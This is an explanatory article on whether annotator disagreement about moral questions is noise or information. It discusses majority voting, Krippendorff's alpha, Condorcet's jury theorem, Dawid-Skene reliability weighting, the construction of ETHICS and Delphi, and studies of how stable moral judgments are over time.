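# Annotator disagreement on moral questions: noise or information

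## What happens when people who label moral questions disagree?

Software that detects moral language, filters abuse or answers ethical questions usually learns from examples that people have labelled. Researchers show each text or case (an item) to several people (the annotators) and record their answers, which often differ on moral questions. Researchers usually settle these differences by majority vote. The most frequent answer becomes the item's gold label, the single answer that counts as correct when they train and test a model, and they discard the others. Since about 2015, a growing number of researchers have instead defended perspectivism, the practice of keeping every annotator's answer and treating the differences as data. The choice between these practices depends largely on whether a minority answer is a mistake or a considered view.

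### One tweet, from labels to test score

Freddie Gray was a Black man whose death in police custody in 2015 set off protests in Baltimore. One tweet from that time reports that he needed spinal surgery after the police beat him, that he was unarmed, and that he "died today". *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) lists the labels annotators gave this tweet. Two people marked harm, two cheating, two betrayal, one authority and one subversion. Two others marked it non-moral. An annotator could pick several moral labels but was supposed to use non-moral alone, so at least four people must have labeled the tweet.

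*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of the same name, containing 35,108 tweets. Its labels come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five foundations, each named for its virtue and paired with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. These make ten labels, and "non-moral" is the eleventh. Annotators mark which of these concerns a tweet expresses. They aren't asked whether the conduct it describes was wrong, so the corpus records how people read moral language, a task related to moral judgment but distinct from it.

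The tweets cover seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a set other researchers had gathered to study hate speech. Every tweet has labels from at least three trained annotators. About 61 percent have three, 22 percent have four, and nearly all the rest have five. Sources disagree on the total number of annotators. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) gives 23, *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) gives 21, and Hoover and colleagues themselves reported 13. Those 13 were undergraduates at the University of Southern California, ten of them left of centre and two right of it, so majority labels in this corpus reflect the judgments of a particular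 group of students.

Researchers apply a rule to combine the annotators' labels into a gold label. Hoover and colleagues count a label as present if at least half of the annotators chose it. Mokhberian and colleagues keep only the most frequent label and break ties at random. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) count a foundation as present if at least one annotator marked it. These rules give quite different results on the Freddie Gray tweet.

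| Rule | Gold label for the tweet |
|---|---|
| At least half, if four people labelled it | Harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral, all at once |
| At least half, if five people labelled it | None |
| Most frequent label, ties broken at random | One of harm, cheating, betrayal or non-moral, by lot |
| Any annotator is enough | Care, fairness, loyalty and authority, with virtues and vices merged |

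This tweet is an extreme case, but ties are common. Among the election tweets, 2,979 gold labels came from an even number of annotators, and the annotators split evenly on 60.7 percent of those labels.

During training, a program reads each tweet and adjusts itself until its output matches the gold label. Researchers then test it by comparing its output with the gold labels on tweets they held back. Hoover and colleagues divided the corpus into ten parts and tested on each in turn. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that were correct with the share of actual positives it found. Their best model scored 0.80 at telling moral tweets from non-moral ones and 0.41 at finding purity. Both scores measure agreement with the majority vote. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, scored the majority label against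 each annotator's answers, as if it were a model, and got F1 values from 0.49 to 0.75 on this corpus. Voting can cancel careless mistakes, but a model that reproduced the vote perfectly would still match some of these annotators far better than others.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. It flatters annotators when one answer is very common, because two people who say "no" to nearly everything will agree nearly always. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

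$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement researchers would expect if they paired all the answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the annotators agree no more than they would by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than they would by chance.

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of ten tweets expresses harm. They both say yes to four, both say no to four, and split on two, so observed disagreement is 0.20. Their twenty answers contain ten yeses and ten noes, so two answers drawn at random differ with probability 0.53, and alpha is about 0.62. Now suppose harm is rare, and the annotators both say no to eight tweets and split on the other two. They still agree on 80 percent of the tweets, but never that a tweet expresses harm. With two yeses and eighteen noes, two answers drawn at random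 differ with probability 0.19, and alpha falls to about −0.06.

This matters in practice because moral labels are often rare. Hoover and colleagues used a related statistic, Fleiss's kappa, and a version adjusted for how common each answer is. For purity in the hate-speech batch, the plain kappa was 0.10 and the adjusted one was 0.98. Only 6 of the batch's 4,961 tweets received purity as a gold label. Annotators agreed that purity was absent from nearly all the tweets but rarely agreed on which ones contained it.

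Ren and colleagues computed alpha for the whole corpus and found low to moderate agreement on all five foundations, with authority, loyalty and purity lowest. They interpreted the gap as a sign that these three are more subjective. That may be right, but the three are also rarer (purity appears in 9 percent of individual annotations, care in 20 percent), and the example above shows how rarity alone can lower alpha. We also can't learn why people differ from any agreement statistic, because ten annotators who make occasional mistakes can produce the same alpha as two camps who firmly hold opposite views.

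### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. Annotators labelled one tweet in the corpus, "no justice, no peace", as "degradation" and "non-moral". Mokhberian and colleagues judge both labels unrelated to the text. "Degradation" does look like a misclick, but "non-moral" is less clearly a mistake, since an annotator might sincerely read the chant as just a slogan.

Other disagreement comes from unclear text. In their guide for annotators, Hoover and colleagues cite a message that calls everything happening with abortion "reprehensible". If the writer is a secular liberal, the complaint is probably about women's rights, and the label "cheating" fits. If the writer is a conservative Christian, "degradation" fits better. The message doesn't indicate which is the case, so two careful readers can reasonably choose different labels.

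Annotators also interpret their instructions differently. The same guide gives the example of a writer who wants to "murder" a dog because it is too cute. An annotator who reads this literally marks it as harm, while one who goes by what the writer evidently meant does not. Hoover and colleagues told annotators to rely on explicit signals and to infer intent only when the inference was strongly defensible, so each annotator still had to decide which inferences met that standard.

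People may also disagree on a moral question because they hold different factual beliefs. Two people may both think that police should use force only against a real threat, and still judge an arrest differently because one of them believes the suspect had a gun. But learning the facts may not resolve most moral disagreement. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues against the popular claim that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance about non-moral matters.

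The remaining disagreement comes from differences in values. The writer of another Freddie Gray tweet is delighted that six officers have been arrested and asks who the thugs are now. According to Mokhberian and colleagues, the labels on it depend on whether the annotator supports what the police did. So annotators' own morals can affect their labels even when the task is about language. With a moral dilemma the effect is direct, because the researcher is asking for the annotator's own verdict. Philosophers disagree about the nature of such conflicts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains, moral realists can treat them as conflicts of belief, like disputes over any other fact, and the main alternative is to see them as clashes of attitude. On the realist view, at least one party to a real contradiction is wrong, but a vote among three students is not a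 reliable way to find out which.

How much each source of disagreement contributes is hard to establish from the labels alone. Falk and Lapesa found medium to high disagreement on more than half of the corpus and tested how well properties of the text could predict it. Properties such as complexity, emotional tone, word choice and irony accounted for about 18 percent of the variation, with complexity contributing the most. The other 82 percent includes slips, misread instructions and whatever the text measures missed, as well as any differences in values. The researchers had no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so they could not test whether those explained any of it.

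### Dissent as error and dissent as information

Mokhberian and colleagues mostly treat disagreement as noise to remove. They measure it on each item by entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is a label's share of the labels the item received. Entropy is zero when everyone picks the same single label. The Freddie Gray tweet scores 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six labels, so it would be among the first items removed. They also tried a finer filter, which removes a single annotator's label when the text is more similar to texts with a different label than to texts with the same one.

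Both filters raised the accuracy of a classifier on the Twitter corpus, while deleting the same amount of data at random did not. The finer filter also helped on a corpus of news articles and one of Reddit comments, where removing high-entropy items did little or nothing. Some of the improvement may come from an easier test set rather than a better classifier, because the researchers removed disputed items before splitting the data into training and test sets.

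Hoover and colleagues took nearly the opposite view when they built the corpus. In the early stages they discussed disagreements and sometimes changed labels. But they told annotators not to adopt shortcuts that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgment, and they wrote that training should "stop short of fabricating agreement". They thought low consensus could indicate that the link between a text and a moral concern is weak or holds only for some readers. Yet they trained their baseline models on the vote, because it was simple and familiar.

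That second view already had a history outside morality. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty described the beliefs that each item has one true label and that disagreement is bad as two of the "myths" of annotation. They proposed collecting many answers and studying the range of reasonable interpretations. Valerio Basile, in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It* (2020), argued against merging labels before testing models on highly subjective tasks. Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Basile then argued for a general "perspectivist turn" in a 2023 paper, and others adopted the name.

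Plank (2022) brought this research together in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* and proposed replacing "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all be right, with "variation", which allows for several right answers. Plank reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. Annotators gave the Freddie Gray tweet both compatible and incompatible labels. Harm and cheating are compatible because a beating can be both cruel and unjust, so an annotator who picked only one has not contradicted an annotator who picked the other. Harm and non-moral are incompatible, so "disagreement" fits that case.

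Plank accepts gold labels for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. Keeping every label does not settle which ones deserve attention, and Plank considers separating errors from signal an open problem. There is some evidence of signal in this corpus: Ren and colleagues predicted individual labels better when their model was given the annotator's identity. But an annotator who habitually misreads the instructions would also give predictable labels. To know whether a minority label is a stable judgment, researchers must at least ask the same person the question again.

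### Why so much of the evidence concerns toxicity

Many of the methods in this field come from work on toxic, hateful or offensive comments, largely for practical reasons. Online platforms want classifiers to help moderate enormous numbers of comments, comments are short and cheap to label, and people plainly differ over what offends them. Annotators' moral values also play a part, and Falk and Lapesa point to earlier research that treats them as a source of variation in offensiveness labels.

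Judging toxicity is still different from judging a moral question. Toxicity annotators judge how language comes across or whether it breaks a rule. The platform that wrote the rule can make it more precise, and some of the dissenting labels are then simply mistakes in applying it. Someone who judges whether a woman may break a promise to her dying father to help her brother has to weigh one obligation against another, and no platform has the authority to define the right answer. A comment can also be offensive without raising a moral question in the sense used by annotators of moral language. In the hate-speech batch of the Twitter corpus, which was collected by searching for words associated with hateful and offensive speech, the majority vote was non-moral for 4,452 of the 4,961 tweets.

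## When does a majority vote make moral labels more accurate?

Annotators skim, misclick and misread idioms. If only one person labels each item, all of that person's mistakes become gold labels. With three or five annotators per item, at least two others usually answer carefully and outvote the person who made the mistake. This is the best reason to treat a minority answer as noise, and it applies to moral questions too. Someone who marks "I kicked my dog" as acceptable is more likely to have misclicked than to believe it, and training a model on that answer would not improve the model.

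The French mathematician Condorcet stated this argument mathematically in 1785. His jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority vote is more likely to be correct than a single judge.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges answer a yes-or-no question that has one correct answer. Each judge is right with probability $p$, and one judge's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that the majority is right is

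$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The sum covers every case in which more than half of the judges are right. As more judges join, $P_n$ rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below it.

If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right 78 percent of the time. With five such judges, it is right 84 percent of the time.

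| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

These averages combine close votes with lopsided ones, which are more accurate. If both answers are equally likely at the outset, a two-to-one vote among 70-percent judges is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. The same is true of a three-to-two vote. All of the improvement comes from wider margins. A unanimous vote of three is right 93 percent of the time, and a unanimous vote of five nearly 99 percent. So even when every assumption holds, a gold label decided by one vote is no more reliable than a single annotator's label.

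The assumption of independence often fails. Suppose each judge is right 90 percent of the time on three quarters of the items but only 10 percent of the time on the rest, where the wording misleads almost everyone. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall. But a majority of three is right on 74 percent of items, instead of the 78 percent it would reach if the judges' errors were independent. Enlarging the panel can't raise accuracy above 75 percent, because extra judges make the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading items. A shared background can have the same effect as misleading wording, and the undergraduates who labelled the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus may well have shared some blind spots.

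Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, also point out that majority voting treats an annotator's judgments of different items as independent, although people bring the same biases to each one. Their evidence comes from labelling hate speech and emotion, which is related to moral judgment but distinct from it.

Researchers rarely check whether annotators are right more often than not, and on some items the minority may know more. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite work by Patton and colleagues (2019) on a related task, labeling aggression in gang-related tweets. Annotators from the communities discussed in the tweets drew on their own experience and chose different labels than graduate students did. Few people on a general crowd-work platform have that experience, so the majority would outvote those who do.

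### Giving reliable annotators more weight

A simple vote gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a remedy in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, where clinicians may describe the same patient differently and nobody has the true answer to compare them with. Their method estimates the true answers and the error rates together. For moral items with the labels "wrong" and "acceptable", it works as follows:

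1. Take the majority answer on each item as the provisional truth.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with it. Estimate how often the annotator says "wrong" about items that are provisionally "wrong", and how often about items that are provisionally "acceptable".
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item, using these rates to decide how much each vote counts.
4. Treat the new probabilities as the provisional truth, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

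Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. The odds that an item is "wrong" are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{acceptable})} = \frac{\pi_w}{\pi_a} \prod_j \frac{P(\text{answer of } j \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{answer of } j \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_a$ are the shares of items that currently count as "wrong" and "acceptable", and the product runs over the annotators $j$ who judged the item. An annotator who clicks at random says "wrong" equally often about both kinds of item. That annotator's ratio is 1, and the vote drops out. This is a real improvement on counting heads when some annotators aren't paying attention. MACE, a later variant by Hovy and colleagues (2013), estimates which annotators are trustworthy and which are probably just guessing.

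### Consistent dissent in a twenty-item example

Suppose five annotators, A to E, each judge the same twenty actions. They all agree on ten, calling five "wrong" and five "acceptable". On the other ten, A, B and C say "wrong" while D and E say "acceptable". Nobody has misclicked, and everyone would give the same answers next month.

The majority vote labels fifteen actions "wrong" and five "acceptable". The next step is to compare each annotator's labels with the majority labels. Adding one to each count, a common precaution, keeps any estimate from being exactly 0 or 1.

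| Annotators | Say "wrong" when the majority says "wrong" | Say "acceptable" when the majority says "wrong" | Say "wrong" when the majority says "acceptable" | Say "acceptable" when the majority says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 16/17 | 1/17 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| D and E | 6/17 | 11/17 | 1/7 | 6/7 |

D and E now appear to miss almost two thirds of the wrong actions. On a disputed item, each "wrong" from A, B or C multiplies the odds by $(16/17)/(1/7)$, or about 6.59. Each "acceptable" from D or E multiplies them by $(11/17)/(6/7)$, or about 0.755, so it barely counts against "wrong" at all. Fifteen items to five gives starting odds of 3 to 1, and the result is

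$$3 \times 6.59^3 \times 0.755^2 \approx 490$$

The method gives odds of about 490 to 1 that the disputed action is "wrong". If the judges were all equally reliable, each correct 70 percent of the time, and the starting odds were even, the same three-to-two vote would give odds of only 2.3 to 1. Reweighting the votes turns a bare majority into near certainty, and further passes hardly change the result.

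This result depends on the starting labels as well as the answers. If a researcher starts by labelling the ten disputed actions "acceptable", as the minority did, the method rates A, B and C as the unreliable annotators. The first pass then gives odds of about 56 to 1 for "acceptable", and later passes settle near 30 to 1. The majority's version fits the data better by the method's own standard, but only because it attributes errors to two people instead of three.

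This behaviour makes sense for medical records, where two clinicians who regularly overlook the same symptom are making a mistake. But D and E might hold a steady moral view, such as that eating meat is fine, and the method counts their consistency as unreliability. It would have rated them as more reliable if they had voiced the same view on only half of the disputed items. They also lose influence on everything else they label, because a "wrong" from D multiplies the odds by only 2.5, compared with 6.6 for a "wrong" from A.

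### How ETHICS excludes disputed items

Another option is to discard disputed items. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues did this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) when they built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments. Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers then relabelled them. The rule for keeping an item varied between parts of the dataset.

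| Part of ETHICS | What annotators judged | Condition for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | At least 4 of 5 agree |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | At least 4 of 5 agree |
| Commonsense morality, short scenarios | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | At least 4 of 5 agree |
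| Commonsense morality, long scenarios | Whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong | At least 100 votes, with at least 95% for one verdict |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour | All 3 agree |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | A majority of 7 agree with every neighbouring comparison in the set |

The justice, deontology and commonsense parts ask for moral judgments proper. Matching a trait to behaviour and ranking pleasantness are related tasks.

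If Condorcet's assumptions hold, excluding disputed items is a good way to remove error. With five judges who are each right 70 percent of the time and two equally likely answers, the four-of-five rule would keep about 56 percent of items and label 94 percent of those correctly. A plain majority vote would keep every item and label 84 percent correctly. In the twenty-item example, the four-of-five rule would delete all ten disputed actions and leave only those everybody agreed on.

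The votes behind the long scenarios come from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users say who was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on comments that gave a clear verdict. Users can read one another's comments before they vote, so a hundred upvotes are less informative than a hundred independent judgments would be.

The researchers kept much of the potential disagreement out of the dataset by not asking about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and by removing highly sexual or political Reddit posts. They wanted to test clear-cut cases under ordinary assumptions. For example, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have had good reason to do it.

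Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether people in another country would agree with the labels, which came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. For each short commonsense scenario in the test set, they collected labels from ten English-speaking annotators from India. The majority matched the existing label 93.9 percent of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. This is decent evidence that some moral judgments are shared across countries and that some disagreement is just confusion. But the scenarios had already passed a test of agreement, so the result doesn't show how the two groups would compare on the ones that failed.

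Excluding contested scenarios also left models with little ability to recognise them. The researchers separately gathered about 1,000 long scenarios on which Reddit users had split roughly evenly (40 to 60 percent agreement), and tested whether models trained on ETHICS were less confident about these than about the clear cases. On a scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 is perfect separation, the best model scored 69 and the other two 58 and 56. These are small models from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may do better.

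### How Delphi came to give single answers

Delphi is a research system that answers moral questions in a few words. It calls "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments drawn from earlier datasets. They used the judgments from these sources "as is", so a majority vote did not necessarily decide each one.

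About 1.5 million of them come from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), which asked crowd workers to write rules of thumb about everyday situations. Each rule combines a judgment, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". The rules are meant to show "varying perspectives", and even one person may hold conflicting rules. The dataset has 292,000 rules and 365,000 sets of labels describing them, so at least three quarters of the rules have only one set. Only one person labeled each of those rules, so there was no vote and no recorded dissent. A small subset of the rules has labels from 50 annotators each, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) draws on 400 of them.

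Jiang and colleagues then turned this material into questions with single answers. In one format, Delphi classifies an action as good, bad or "discretionary", meaning that it's up to the individual. In another, it accepts or rejects a moral statement. For this format, the researchers took a rule such as "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and paired it with "Yes, it's ok". A partly automatic procedure then reversed the rule to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and paired that with "No, it's ok". This produced about 478,000 examples. No annotator gave the "no" answer, and using it as a label assumes that anyone who holds the opposite view is mistaken.

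The smaller sources also supplied one answer per item. For *Moral Stories*, crowd workers were asked to write one action that followed a norm and one that broke it, so the writing task determined which action was labelled "good" and which "bad". The researchers also took posts with offensive or lewd implications from a dataset about social bias and labelled the act of posting them "bad", which turns a judgment of offence into a moral one. They also used the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, from which disputed items had already been removed.

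To test Delphi, the researchers had three evaluators judge whether each answer in a random sample was plausible, and they used the majority vote. By this measure, Delphi got 91.2 percent of its free-form answers and 94.3 percent of its yes-or-no answers right. The paper's main result, 92.8 percent, is the average of the two. But finding an answer plausible is easier than agreeing with it. A fair-minded evaluator could find both "it's okay" and "it's rude" plausible for the same action.

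In a stricter test against the stored labels, Delphi matched the three-way label of good, discretionary or bad 80.4 percent of the time. Merging "good" with "discretionary" raised the score to 93.5 percent. So about two thirds of the mismatches were over whether an action was good or merely permissible, and thoughtful people could easily disagree about that.

In 2021, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 percent of the time. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they kept the same training data and figure but described them more cautiously, saying that Delphi's predictions match the labels of crowd workers, who were mainly educated, white and American. The later description is easier to defend because what most people in a particular group think about an action is a factual question, and asking more of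 them brings a researcher closer to the answer.

The team also built a revised model, Delphi+, whose training data kept some disagreement. They selected 78,131 questions that users had put to the public demonstration, showed each question and Delphi's answer to at least three annotators, and asked for corrections. When annotators gave different answers, the team included every answer in the training set. But Delphi+ still gives one answer at a time. If two annotators say "bad" and one says "okay", a model that learns those proportions and then picks the most likely answer will say "bad".

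### Moving language models towards a consensus

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied reliability weighting to language models instead of people. A language model wrote short, neutral summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used. Eight models then scored how acceptable each case was, from 0 to 1, under five headings, including justice, deontology and utilitarianism.

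Their method resembles Dawid and Skene's but handles scores instead of yes-or-no labels. It assumes that each case has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, under each heading. Each model's scores should cluster around one average for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. The calculation starts with these averages near 1 and 0. It then alternates between combining the scores into a consensus probability for each case and using that consensus to re-estimate each model's averages and spread. A model counts for more if its two averages stay close to 1 and 0 and its scores vary little around them.

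If a model differs greatly from the consensus on a theory, the researchers retrain a small part of it. They copy the tokens in the theory's name, such as "deontology", and add a small output layer. They then adjust this layer and the numbers that represent the copies inside the model. Training moves the model's predictions towards the consensus, while a penalty keeps the new representations close to the original ones.

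Yuan and colleagues write that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and they aim for "coherence over correctness". They also want to separate reasonable alternative views from poor performance, which they describe as systematic divergence that probably comes from a conceptual misunderstanding. The two are hard to separate with their method. In the twenty-item example, D and E diverged systematically from the others because they held a different view, but their answers alone could not show whether they had misunderstood anything.

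The researchers suggest that if retraining brings a model closer to the consensus, the consensus probably contains coherent moral knowledge. That inference seems weak, since a model can learn many regular patterns, including biased ones. The assumption of independence is doubtful here too. The formula multiplies the eight models' evidence together, but four of them belong to Meta's Llama family and two are OpenAI's, so they probably share some errors.

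### Where the correct answer comes from

Condorcet's theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer. Without one, the probability that a judge is right has no meaning, and neither does the improvement from 70 to 78 percent. Some labelling tasks easily meet this condition. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, asked workers to rank situations from the perspective of a typical American. A survey could check those rankings, and a worker with unusual tastes could get them wrong.

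A contested moral question is harder to fit into this scheme. Jiang and colleagues compared pooling moral judgments to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses is often closer to the truth than a single guess. They offered this as an argument that believers in objective moral truth could make, and took no position on it. But the jar contains a definite number of marbles before anyone guesses, and we can count them to check how accurate the crowd is.

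Nobody can check annotators' accuracy this way on whether a woman should break a promise to her dying father. Their usual agreement with the majority doesn't show that they are competent unless we assume the majority is right. Even someone who believes that her case has an objectively correct answer needs a separate reason to think that annotators find it more often than not. If they are usually wrong, the theorem implies that a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. And if reasonable people can settle her case differently, the two minority labels in a three-to-two split are not errors. Justifying a single gold label therefore requires an argument that the item has one correct answer, which the theorem does not provide.

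## How much moral disagreement is inconsistency, and how much follows people's values?

Researchers can ask the people in the minority the same question again to see whether they give the same answer. This is simpler than finding out whether a contested moral question has one correct answer, which a vote can't show. Outvoting the minority loses very little unless they repeat their answer, in which case the vote removes a view that somebody holds.

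### Why one answer per person is not enough

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, and 700 say no. Two different kinds of group could produce this result. In one, 700 people always say no and 300 always say yes. The 300 show stable dissent, because they would give the same minority answer next week. In the other, nobody has a firm view, and each person says no 70 percent of the time. This is occasion noise, which means that one person's answers to the same question vary from time to time without any change of view.

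In both groups, answers split 70 to 30, so two people picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. When the researcher repeats the question, nobody in the first group changes their answer, but 42 percent of the second group do. People in the second group therefore disagree with their own earlier answers as often as they disagree with strangers. Real groups fall somewhere in between. To find where a group falls, a researcher compares how often people change their own answers with how often two people disagree.

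*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons a label can differ from the truth, including the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as tiredness. In the paper's example, an annotator who knows little medicine twice rejects the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The same annotator accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it the next time. A researcher who saw only one wrong answer to each claim couldn't tell the lasting gap in knowledge from the lapse. On a moral question, a lasting difference between annotators need not be a mistake. Chew and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their model, in which each annotator can have their own true label for an item.

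Asking annotators the same question twice is the most direct test of inconsistency available, but it can mislead. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, while people who have thought the matter over may change it for good reasons. In *Consistency is key*, Abercrombie and colleagues propose using this test on language data generally, to separate the sources of variation in labels. They call the measure intra-annotator agreement, meaning annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels.

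### Sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave a mostly British online sample the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone can sacrifice one person to save five others. For example, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poison gas from a room with five workers into a room with one, and a surgeon can kill a patient to supply five others with organs. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

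The analysis covered 288 people who completed the first two rounds and passed attention checks. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half of the ratings moved by at least a point. Many of those moves were small, but 14 percent of judgments crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these moved by 3.6 points on average. The gas dilemma had the most reversals (20 percent) and the surgeon dilemma had the fewest (8 percent). Between the second and third rounds, the correlation was 0.74 and the reversal rate was 12 percent.

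A few careless people could not have produced this pattern. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment between the first two rounds, and most of those reversed only one. The dilemmas don't seem unusually confusing either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their result with earlier studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much they agree with general moral statements. Its correlations over time ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another.

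Some people may have reversed their judgments for good reasons, in which case their new answers should have lasted. But the odds of reversing a judgment between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it between the first two. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist, which may go too far. With an overall reversal rate of 12 percent, odds of that size mean that only about a third of the early reversals were followed by another. If people's answers simply varied around a fixed tendency, the figure would be close to half, because someone who reversed a judgment is equally likely to have given their usual answer first or second. So some of the changes probably lasted.

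Other evidence suggests that reasons played a fairly small part in the reversals. People who scored high on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were not clearly more likely to change their judgments. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for just under a fifth of the reversals. People don't always know why they changed an answer, so this figure may be too low, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for reasons to explain most of the reversals.

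The researchers also point out that if a study uses a single dilemma to decide whether someone is a utilitarian (a person who judges acts by their overall consequences), about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later. A dataset that stores one answer per annotator has the same weakness.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Sacrificial dilemmas are far-fetched, and they ask whether someone should act at all. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied a choice closer to one that hospitals face. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant, and weight.

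Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each session and could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed data from the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. For each repeated pair, they calculated response stability, the percentage of times a person gave their most frequent answer. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable, and the lowest possible score is 50 percent.

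On the three easy repeated pairs, more than 99 percent of all answers favoured the same patient, and average stability was also at least 99 percent. On the three contested pairs, the more popular patient received between 53 and 72 percent of the answers, and average stability fell to between 86 and 88 percent. On each contested pair, some participants chose the same patient every time, while others split their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

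Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. Stability was 93.1 percent across all the repeated pairs and 92.1 percent among answers that took at least nine seconds. On the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, a median of eight seconds instead of six. A researcher who discards fast answers to remove noise would therefore keep much of this variation.

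A better explanation is that the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, then used those weights to score both patients. Participants' answers tended to be less stable when the scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability on the contested pairs. People apparently waver when their own standards give two patients nearly equal claims. Some may be indifferent, in which case choosing a different patient on another day does not contradict anything they believe.

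Another analysis of the same data makes people look much less consistent. The researchers trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs. Models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73 percent. The extra data probably raised the second figure, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Some of the apparent inconsistency also comes from learning a person's views from only about 60 answers. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, the models of their separate sessions agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. The repeated pairs are therefore better evidence of how consistent people are.

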